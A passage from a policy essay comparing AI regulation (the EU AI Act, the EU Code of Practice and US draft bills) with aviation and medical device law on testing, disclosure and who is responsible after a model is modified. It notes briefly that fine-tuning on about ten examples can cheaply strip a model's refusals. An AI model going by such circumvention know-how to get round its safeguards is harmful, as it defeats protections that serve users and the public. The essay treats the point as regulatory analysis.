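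Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would be easier on developers. The government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The July FRONTIER text has the same fee rule for its audits, but it also requires the largest developers' verifiers to be licensed. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) points out that evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a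 model, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators.

This reverses the burden of proof in aviation, where a manufacturer can't sell an aircraft until it has shown that the aircraft is safe. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it, arguing that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

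Anthropic's plans barely cover adapters. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy framework behind the draft, would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

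### Must a developer test for changes that others will make?

The EU Code largely places this burden on the developers who sign it. They must test the model with the tools and scaffolding they expect it to have in use, and as skillfully as a realistic attacker could, which can include fine-tuning. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they release the model. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't rely on refusals that someone might remove by fine-tuning on ten examples for a few cents of computing.

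OpenAI did something like this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, tested it, and concluded that it stayed below the danger level in its own safety policy. For an open-weight model, this is much better evidence than the original model's refusal rate. But the result reflects the training methods and tools available at the time, and the weights will be available for years.

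American law is vaguer. An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe how their testing addressed the possibility that someone would modify the model to create hazardous abilities. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes the passage. SB 53 has no such explicit requirement. Under the July FRONTIER text, a new fine-tuning service or a release of weights can count as a "substantial modification", which obliges the developer to publish a report with its risk assessments. The developer would have to assess the risk when it made the model available for others to modify, but not each time someone modified it.

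That seems a sensible place to draw the line. A developer can test what happens when someone removes a model's refusals or gives it a web browser, because those changes are common and predictable, but it can't test the effect of several thousand triage labels that a hospital's nurses haven't written yet. Aviation law doesn't require an aircraft's designer to do that kind of testing either.

### A product with no intended use

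Engineers can judge whether an airliner is safe because they know it will carry passengers between runways, within set weights and speeds. The FDA can weigh a heart valve's risks because it knows which patients will get one. A general-purpose model may write a school essay and then judge how urgent a patient's chest pain is, and no error rate is acceptable for both. This weakens the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made between AI and cars, aircraft and medicines when arguing for stricter oversight, as Quartz (2026) reported.

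Supporters of upstream testing can reply that some hazards depend little on the product a model is built into. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous in a tutoring app or on a hospital website, since the person asking doesn't care what the product is for. Anthropic's framework covers only four risks, all roughly of this kind: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The four compulsory risks in the EU Code overlap heavily with them.

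Aircraft engines offer a precedent because they have their own type certificates. The engine maker must show, for example, that the casing will contain a broken fan blade, and it can do so on a test stand without knowing which airliner will carry the engine. The aircraft manufacturer must then show that the engine is safe as installed. US medical device law, by contrast, generally exempts component makers, so the company that sells the finished device is responsible for every part. That works for parts the device maker can test thoroughly, such as a battery or a valve spring, but less well for a frontier model that a software company can reach only over the internet.

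So the lack of a fixed use limits what an upstream safety case can cover, but doesn't rule one out. Suppose 60 hospitals run the message sorter and each loses one patient because it ranked a heart attack as "this week". The July FRONTIER text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised crime or attack, or a loss of control. Sixty separate deaths from bad triage would not count, so someone further down the chain has to show that the sorter ranks messages correctly.

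The harder problem is that there is no agreed threshold for passing, even for hazards that don't depend on how a model is used. No agreed figure defines how much help with a pathogen is too much, comparable to the 90-second limit for evacuating an aircraft. The July FRONTIER text uses the logic of medical device law, testing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the FDA makes that judgment for one treatment and one group of patients, while the benefits of a general-purpose model range from homework help to drug research. Read literally, the test also allows a model to carry more catastrophic risk the more useful it is.

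It also matters who sets the safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in September to give that job to the government, not AI companies. Hashim notes that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The July FRONTIER text falls in between, because the regulator would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each private verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. These verifiers would decide much of what to check for as well as do the checking, whereas the company employees who check compliance for the FAA use standards that the FAA has written.

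## What the maker must tell the companies that follow

Test results help the software company behind the message sorter only if the developer shares them. Aircraft and device makers have long had to pass safety information to the people who operate and repair their products. Even so, Boeing left a flight-control function out of its pilots' manual, and hospitals that followed the cleaning instructions for one type of medical scope went on infecting patients. The AI Act also requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models, but most of the details it prescribes concern how to connect a model, and few concern how it fails.

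### Flight manuals and maintenance instructions

The FAA's *Operating limitations* (2014) requires an airliner's flight manual to include speed limits, weight and balance limits, the minimum crew, and procedures for malfunctions and foreseeable emergencies. *14 C.F.R. § 25.1581* adds any other information necessary for safe operation because of the aircraft's design or handling. The manufacturer must keep FAA-approved material separate from the rest so pilots can tell binding limits from advice.

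The manual must also warn pilots about some actions that can break the aircraft. In 2001 the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 moved the rudder sharply back and forth after take-off from New York. The tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. Since 2010 the FAA has required manuals to warn that large, rapidly alternating control movements can cause structural failure at any speed.

Mechanics get a separate set of documents. eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections* requires the holder of a type certificate or supplemental type certificate to give the owner a complete set of maintenance instructions. The holder must also make the instructions, and any later changes, available to anyone the regulations require to follow them. The standards, as copied on CustomsMobile, require a separate section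 for mandatory replacement times and structural inspection intervals.

Manufacturers that also sell repairs have a reason to keep these instructions from competing workshops. The FAA (2011) therefore declared in a notice that it was unacceptable to use contract terms to control how an owner uses the maintenance instructions. The agency adopted the policy in 2012 (AIN, *FAA Rules That TC and STC Holders Cannot Limit ICAs*, 2012). A workshop can demand the instructions only if it has current or prospective work that requires them. In a later letter about a repair company called Piedmont, the FAA explained that a propeller's design holder had to provide the complete instructions because Piedmont needed them for its work.

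### What Boeing left out

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tends to push the plane's nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly.

In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser about four times as far. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about this change. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised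 Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots kept pulling the nose back up without knowing what was pushing it down, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the lack of any guidance on MCAS in manuals and training. Boeing had learned in 2017 that an alert meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet, but it told airlines only after the crash.

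Boeing and the FAA sent out an emergency procedure within ten days without naming MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault and cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. They couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying, and another 157 people died. Better information would probably have helped the Lion Air pilots, but it didn't make the design safe, and Boeing had to change the software before the MAX could fly again.

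Boeing left MCAS out of the detailed operating manual that pilots study, and the rules on manuals did little to prevent this. Even the rules for the shorter, FAA-approved manual were ambiguous. They require whatever information is necessary for safe operation but exclude information on matters outside the crew's control, and MCAS ran automatically.

Congress addressed this in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the failure modes of any system that operates critical flight controls without a pilot's command. Manuals must describe each such system and what the crew should do if it fails. The FAA's *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information* explains that a manufacturer must also disclose any design change that would materially alter what it previously told the agency. This rule closely fits the MCAS case, in which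 the FAA had agreed to the omission based on an outdated description.

### Cleaning instructions that didn't work

In US device law, eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines adequate directions as ones that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes. Directions can be inadequate because they omit a dose, a preparation step or a common use of the device.

Nobody could write such directions for a heart valve, so prescription devices are exempt on certain conditions. Under the FDA's *Prescription devices* (2024), the maker must instead give licensed practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including relevant hazards, side effects and precautions. The maker can omit from the package any information that practitioners commonly know.

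A less prominent exemption in the same rules is closer to the situation of an AI adapter. A device sold for use in manufacturing another device needs no directions for use if its label carries a short caution that it is intended for manufacturing. The company making the finished device has to get the information from its supplier, usually by contract. The labelling rules therefore do very little for a manufacturer in the middle of the chain, though they help the doctor at the end a good deal.

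Duodenoscopes show that a maker's instructions can fail. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera that doctors pass down the throat to treat blocked bile and pancreatic ducts. American doctors used them in more than 500,000 procedures a year, and hospitals cleaned each one between patients according to the maker's instructions. A small movable part at the tip has crevices where bacteria can survive even careful cleaning.

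Thirty-nine patients in north-eastern Illinois picked up a highly drug-resistant strain of *E. coli* in 2013. Most had undergone a duodenoscope procedure at one hospital, and investigators found no lapses in how the hospital cleaned the scopes. In a 2016 report, Democratic staff of a US Senate committee counted at least 250 infected patients worldwide in 25 outbreaks between 2012 and 2015. They also found that Olympus, the largest supplier, had warned European hospitals in January 2013 but had not sent American hospitals the same warning.

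In October 2015 the FDA ordered Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax to study how their scopes fared in ordinary hospitals. Cleaning staff often found the instructions hard to understand and follow. In results the FDA published in 2019, up to 5.4% of properly collected samples from cleaned scopes contained organisms likely to cause disease.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 began requiring makers of certain reusable devices to include validated cleaning instructions, with the supporting data, in their 510(k) submissions. In 2019 the FDA advised hospitals to move to duodenoscopes with disposable parts, in effect accepting that better-worded instructions wouldn't solve the problem.

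Boeing could have described MCAS in a page, because its engineers knew what the software did. The scope makers first had to find out whether hospital staff could get the device clean. A duty to inform would have achieved little for them without a duty to test, and the same is true of many questions an adapter would ask a model's developer.

### What Article 53 requires

The documentation duty in the European Commission's *Article 53* already applies. It requires a developer to give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer must also keep the documentation up to date.

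The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum a developer must tell companies that build on its model, including the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list omits evaluation results, which the developer keeps in a separate file that the AI Office and national authorities can request. It also omits known failure modes, so a developer could complete every item without disclosing that its model often misses heart attacks described in everyday words. If someone challenged the developer, it would struggle to show that the adapter had a good understanding of the model's limitations.

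The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's Code of Practice, shows how a signatory would divide the information among its recipients. The AI Office receives its share only on request.

| Information | Adapter | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Means of connecting the model to a system | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | Two significant figures |
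| Broad origin of the data, such as web crawling | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | Yes |
| Methods for addressing bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Main stages of training | No | Yes |

The company building the message sorter would learn that the developer had collected web pages, but not whether the data covered healthcare or which languages patients might safely write in. It could ask the developer for these details. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories provide further information that an adapter needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. This provision is probably the most useful part of the arrangement, although an adapter has to know what to ask for, and the developer can still invoke trade secrets.

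Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duty if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### The amended Article 25

The July 2026 amendment added a duty much closer to the one Congress imposed after the MAX crashes. It concerns a company that takes over as provider of a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it. The earlier version of Article 25 already made the original provider cooperate with its successor in general terms. The European Union has now specified that this includes, where relevant:

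- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The duty applies to the original provider of an AI system, so a developer that supplies only a model may not have it. If the software company had repurposed a developer's finished chatbot for triage, the developer would owe the company all three. Because the company started from a model, the duty is more likely to fall on the company if the hospital later makes a substantial modification to the sorter.

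The European Commission's *Article 25* also exempts a provider from these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a cautious legal department has good reason to add one. The provision could then fail to help the adapters who most need to know a product's weaknesses.

A different paragraph covers model suppliers, and the amendment extended it to mention AI models by name. The provider of a high-risk system and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. A developer of a small open-weight model may therefore owe no documentation under Article 53 and still need a written agreement with every company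 that puts the model into a high-risk system. It is unclear how the developer could sign agreements with companies it has never heard of. Licence terms might be enough if a regulator accepted that a standard licence can specify what a particular hospital product needs.

For hosted models, the difficulty is bargaining power. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to settle testing, failure modes, model updates, audit rights and incident support by contract. A large bank might get such terms from a frontier developer, but a company selling message sorters to a few dozen hospitals will more likely get the standard ones. The AI Office may recommend model terms, but these would be voluntary. The Commission has also planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

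Aviation law handles this better. The FAA gives the owner a right to the maintenance instructions and stops the manufacturer from restricting that right by contract, whereas the EU lets the contract determine much of what the adapter gets. Article 25 also will not help anyone soon, because it takes effect only with the other high-risk rules, which have been delayed.

### What developers disclose

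The broadest measure of public disclosure is an index from Stanford and other universities. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, according to AICatNews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM led with 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models after release.

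Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and added companies it had not scored before. The scores also cover models that developers have since replaced, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Even so, IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose almost everything on the list.

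The index counts only public information, and an adapter may get more privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information in private, and that recent laws encourage this. Private disclosure could suit an adapter well if the adapter received it, but much of it goes to regulators.

Frontier developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The cards are strongest on dangerous abilities, refusals and general performance, but some include tests closer to a particular product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria that doctors wrote. Some of those conversations involve emergencies, so the scores would have been useful. However, they measure how well the model replies,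 which doesn't establish how often it would put a message from a patient with chest pain in the wrong category.

The software company would want at least the following, and could count on getting none of it:

- The original model's error rate on emergencies described in everyday language, by age, sex and native language. The developer has probably never measured this.
- The share of medical text in the training data. Neither Annex XII nor the adapter's part of the Code's form includes it.
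- Failures that other customers have reported in similar products. The developer may have a file of these, but no item in Annex XII covers them.
- The effect of medical fine-tuning on this particular model's accuracy and refusals. For a recent model, there may be no study at all.
- A record of exactly which version of the model handled each message, with warning before a hosted version changes.

Investigating a mistake depends on having version records. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), describe companies whose logs record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt or the settings. With logs like these, if the woman with the heavy arm complained in the autumn, the hospital might be unable to tell which configuration had labelled her message "this week".

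The software company can fill some of these gaps with its own tests, for example by checking where the model ranks 200 invented messages that describe heart attacks without the word "chest". But the company can't inspect the training data or learn from another hospital's near miss, and a small company may not think to test for a weakness that the developer already knows about.

### Reasons to withhold

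A developer is justified in keeping some information secret. It may have spent very large sums on its data and training methods, and an adapter may also work with the developer's rivals. Security is a stronger reason. A list of the exact prompts that defeat a model's refusals would help an attacker, and a document sent to thousands of adapters will leak. Other customers' incident reports may also contain patients' details.

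These reasons mostly justify withholding information about how to copy or break a model, but not how often it makes a given kind of mistake. Aircraft maintenance instructions similarly tell a mechanic when to replace a part without giving a rival everything needed to manufacture it. A developer could report that its model under-ranks one heart attack in 20 when the patient doesn't mention chest pain. That figure wouldn't reveal a training method or help someone make a weapon. For weaknesses that attackers could exploit, the developer could publish the type of attack and its success rate, and show working examples only to adapters it has vetted.

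The AI Act leaves much of this judgement to the developer. Article 53 protects trade secrets in general terms and doesn't distinguish a training recipe from an error rate. Article 25 protects them when an original provider hands over to a new one, but its trade-secret clause doesn't mention the written agreements between suppliers and providers. A developer might therefore find it harder to withhold information as a trade secret from an adapter that needs it to comply, though it could still decline the contract.

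Boeing's conduct is a reason to be wary of leaving the choice to the seller. The company left MCAS out of the manual to spare its customers the cost of training, not to protect a trade secret. A developer could have a similar motive to play down a weakness that would oblige adapters to add a nurse's review, and an adapter would find it hard to tell that motive from a genuine security concern. The AI Office is better placed to tell, since it can demand the developer's evaluation results and compare them with what the adapters received.

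## When a modifier takes on the maker's duties

A company that changes someone else's product sometimes has to take over the maker's duties for it. Aviation and medical device regulators decide this mostly by how the change affects the product. The EU uses a similar test for finished AI systems. For general-purpose models, though, it relies mainly on how much computing power the modifier used, which is easier to measure but a poor guide to safety.

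### Major changes to an aircraft

Under Section 21.93 of the FAA's certification rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Swapping a reading light for one of the same weight and power is minor, but mounting a satellite internet antenna on the roof of an airliner is major because it involves cutting holes in a pressurised fuselage and adds drag, weight and electrical load.

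Minor changes need approval too, but a company can make them using a method the FAA has already accepted, without first submitting its data. For a major change, the original maker can amend its own type certificate or apply for a supplemental type certificate (STC). Anyone else needs an STC.

The antenna company goes through a smaller version of the original certification, covering the antenna and everything it affects. The resulting certificate covers the change and its effect on the original design for every aircraft model it lists.

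The STC holder then has continuing duties for its change. It must supply maintenance instructions, report certain failures to the FAA, and give written permission to anyone who uses the certificate to alter an aircraft. The original maker remains responsible for its own design.

This arrangement has two weak points. First, the applicant has no general right to the original maker's design data, so it may have to measure and reverse-engineer the parts it wants to change. Second, an aircraft may have several STCs held by companies that have never spoken to each other, so STCs usually include an instruction for the installer to check that the new change is compatible with earlier ones. People have died after approved modifications interacted badly with the rest of an aircraft.

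Some changes are too large for an STC. Under section 21.19, the company needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again. One example in FAA guidance is moving from a high wing to a low one. Few changes go that far. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, for example, as an amendment to a type certificate it had first issued in 1967.

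Between these extremes, a "significant" change generally has to meet current safety standards in the areas it affects, instead of the older ones that applied to the original. The FAA considers a change together with all previous relevant ones when deciding whether it is significant, which makes it harder to avoid newer standards by splitting a big redesign into small steps.

### Servicing and remanufacturing a device

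Medical device law similarly distinguishes servicing from remanufacturing. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), which is non-binding guidance, defines servicing as repair or maintenance that returns a device to its maker's safety and performance specifications and its original intended use. Replacing a capacitor with an equivalent one is servicing. Installing a new image reconstruction method in a CT scanner is probably remanufacturing, because it changes how the device works.

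For most hardware changes, the company tests the device or assesses its risks. A change is significant if it takes the device outside the maker's specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly alters an existing one. Improvements and unintended side effects count as changes. The company also has to compare the combined effect of its changes with the device as the maker legally sold it, so a series of small changes can together be significant. Removing or bypassing an alarm or another safety feature is likely to be remanufacturing, even if the company calls itself a servicer.

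The FDA treats software more strictly because traditional statistical methods can't determine how likely software is to fail. Its guidance lists activities that probably aren't remanufacturing, such as installing the maker's updates, restoring an earlier configuration, scanning for viruses and managing user accounts. Other software changes are likely to be remanufacturing, unless the company can document why its change doesn't significantly affect performance, safety or intended use.

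Suppose the FDA had cleared the message sorter as a device. The hospital's IT staff could reinstall it or add a user without much worry. If they retrained it on the hospital's own messages, or removed a rule that sends uncertain cases to a nurse, the hospital would probably become a remanufacturer. It would then have to register with the FDA, report adverse events, run a quality system and perhaps get its own clearance. Most hospitals would ask the software company to make the change instead.

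This test suits fine-tuning well because a modifier can damage a model without noticing, and the FDA can ask for a justification without first proving damage. But it also covers harmless changes. For example, rewording one line of the sorter's instructions is a software change, so someone would have to write down why it was safe.

Makers face a similar question when they change their own devices. Under 21 CFR 807.81, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The word "could" means the maker has to decide before it knows the actual effect. Under FDA guidance on software, changes made only to improve cybersecurity or to restore the cleared specifications generally don't need a new 510(k). The agency can also approve a plan for later changes in advance. Rebuilding the sorter on a different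 model would very probably require a new clearance.

Under Article 16 of the EU's medical device regulation, another company takes on the manufacturer's obligations if it sells the device under its own name, changes the intended purpose, or modifies the device so that compliance "may be affected". There are exceptions, such as when the company has an agreement under which the label names the original manufacturer as responsible, or when it adapts a device for an individual patient without changing the device's purpose.

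### The three triggers in Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act follows the same pattern for finished AI systems. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
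- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the message sorter is high-risk, the hospital would meet the first condition by offering it to neighbouring clinics as "Riverside Triage", even with no other changes, and could meet the second by retraining it. It would meet the third condition by cancelling the contract and having an ordinary office chatbot rank patients by urgency.

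The branding trigger is the easiest to check and the least related to risk. It mainly gives regulators and patients a company they can identify. The Act lets the parties allocate the obligations differently by contract.

Once a trigger applies, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, although it may have to help its successor in the ways Article 25 now lists. Under aviation law, an antenna company never becomes responsible for the wings. But a hospital that substantially modified the sorter would take on the provider's duties for the whole system, including parts it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

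#### Substantial modification

Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 16 of the device regulation has no exemption for planned changes, and a possible effect on compliance is enough. If the sorter is both a medical device and a high-risk AI system, the same retraining could make the hospital a manufacturer under the device regulation but not a provider under the Act.

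The exemption for planned changes gives the original provider a lot of influence. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which determines who has to assess later changes. A software company that tests its sorter with several hospitals' data could include local retraining in its plan. A company that wants to avoid the work could assess only one fixed version, so that any hospital that retrained it would become the provider.

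Schnurr works through the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. If the initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the department does only one of the following:

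- It uses the system for every job the company advertises.
- It retrains the system on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts how well it works for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.

In the last case, the system may reject different people even though nobody changes the code or the training data. The sorter could have a similar setting for how confident it must be before it labels a message "now". A hospital that raised it to reduce interruptions would get fewer alerts and miss more emergencies. I expect the software company would have to anticipate this because it added the setting, and it could limit the range of values the hospital can choose.

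The test also works badly for systems that feed into each other. Schnurr describes a hospital with four such systems, each from a different vendor. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score affects both the anaesthesia advice and the sensitivity of the ward alarms. The alarm system's output feeds into decisions about beds and discharge. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score now indicates a different level of risk, so the alarm system may get worse even though nobody changed it.

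An aircraft installer would have to check for this kind of conflict, but the triggers in Article 25 apply to one system at a time, so the change may not qualify as a substantial modification. In practice only the hospital can see all four systems, and it has little reason to suspect that an accuracy improvement will cause trouble elsewhere.

#### A new high-risk purpose

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing a general chatbot's purpose, even if it doesn't change the chatbot itself. This clearly happens when it builds a tool on the chatbot that filters job applicants and produces a ranked shortlist. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which HR staff then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees while still ranking the candidates themselves. If this use counted as a change of purpose, many ordinary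 employers would become providers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, address part of the problem. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, the guidelines base a system's intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk from the start.

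A chatbot vendor would then have a strong reason to rule out patient triage in its terms of service. If the hospital used the chatbot for triage anyway, the hospital would become the provider, and the vendor could also escape the duty to help it. That seems fair when a hospital deliberately ignores the terms, but it is harder to defend when a few receptionists start pasting messages into the chatbot on busy evenings and no manager has decided to adopt a triage system.

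Software that acts on its own makes this even harder. An assistant with access to a company's files and tools might start comparing job applicants while doing another task. Schnurr considers the purpose trigger badly suited to such cases, because the system's behaviour creates the high-risk use without any operator choosing it.

*Article 96* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr.

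### The one-third criterion for models

Article 25 of the AI Act covers AI systems. Under the Act, companies may also modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled this gap in July of that year. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

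The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold because the same training data costs more computation on a larger model. A common approximation shows why:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For a modifier that trains all of a model's parameters, the criterion amounts to using about a third as many tokens (words or parts of words) as the original developer did. The Commission expects a change on this scale to alter the model significantly, and thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk.

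If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the relative one. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has limited duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it may also need a representative there. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission mentions only the documentation when it describes these limits in its FAQ, so a modifier that read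 nothing else could badly underestimate its duties.

The criterion never applies to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later development by that provider, or on its behalf, is always part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the guidelines, who controls the weights may matter, for example when a model is fine-tuned through an interface. Someone who adapts a model through the developer's fine-tuning service might therefore not count as the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a similar position in a later AI Office FAQ, under which the obligations can shift with the degree of modification and with operational control.

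#### Working the numbers

Suppose a developer used 3×10^25 FLOP to train a model with systemic risk, and a modifier uses another 6×10^24 to train it further on medicine. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 10^25, so the modifier stays below it and doesn't become the model's provider. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold drops to 3.3×10^24. The same training then exceeds the threshold, and the modifier becomes a provider with all the systemic-risk duties.

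The effect is larger for models below the systemic-risk category. If training the original model took 5×10^24 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7×10^24 FLOP for an adapter that knows that figure and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for one that doesn't, a difference of about 50 times.

Adapters won't always know whether they have used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Annex XII of the Act doesn't require the developer to tell them that figure, and the Code's form gives them only a size range for the model. If that range is 100 to 500 billion parameters, and an adapter guesses that training used between 20 and 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives a training compute between 1.2×10^25 and 1.5×10^26. A third of that is between 4×10^24 and 5×10^25, and the adapter's 6×10^24 falls inside this range. It would be sensible to ask the developer for the training compute in writing.

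The message sorter is far below all of these thresholds. Training a 100-billion-parameter model three times over on 5,000 messages of 200 tokens each means processing three million tokens. That takes about 1.8×10^18 FLOP, less than one five-millionth of 10^25.

But a modifier can damage a model with very little compute. Training on the ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used against GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would be negligible on this scale. Small changes can also add ability. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that improve models after their initial training. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

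The Commission could in principle treat a small change as significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines this way. But the Commission's FAQ reads more like a fixed rule. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third.

A company that had removed a model's refusals could also cite another part of the guidelines, under which the Commission won't accept safeguards as a developer's reason for claiming that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The company could argue that if safeguards don't lower systemic risk for this purpose, removing them doesn't raise it. I doubt this would persuade a court, but the guidelines don't rule it out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

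#### Composer 2

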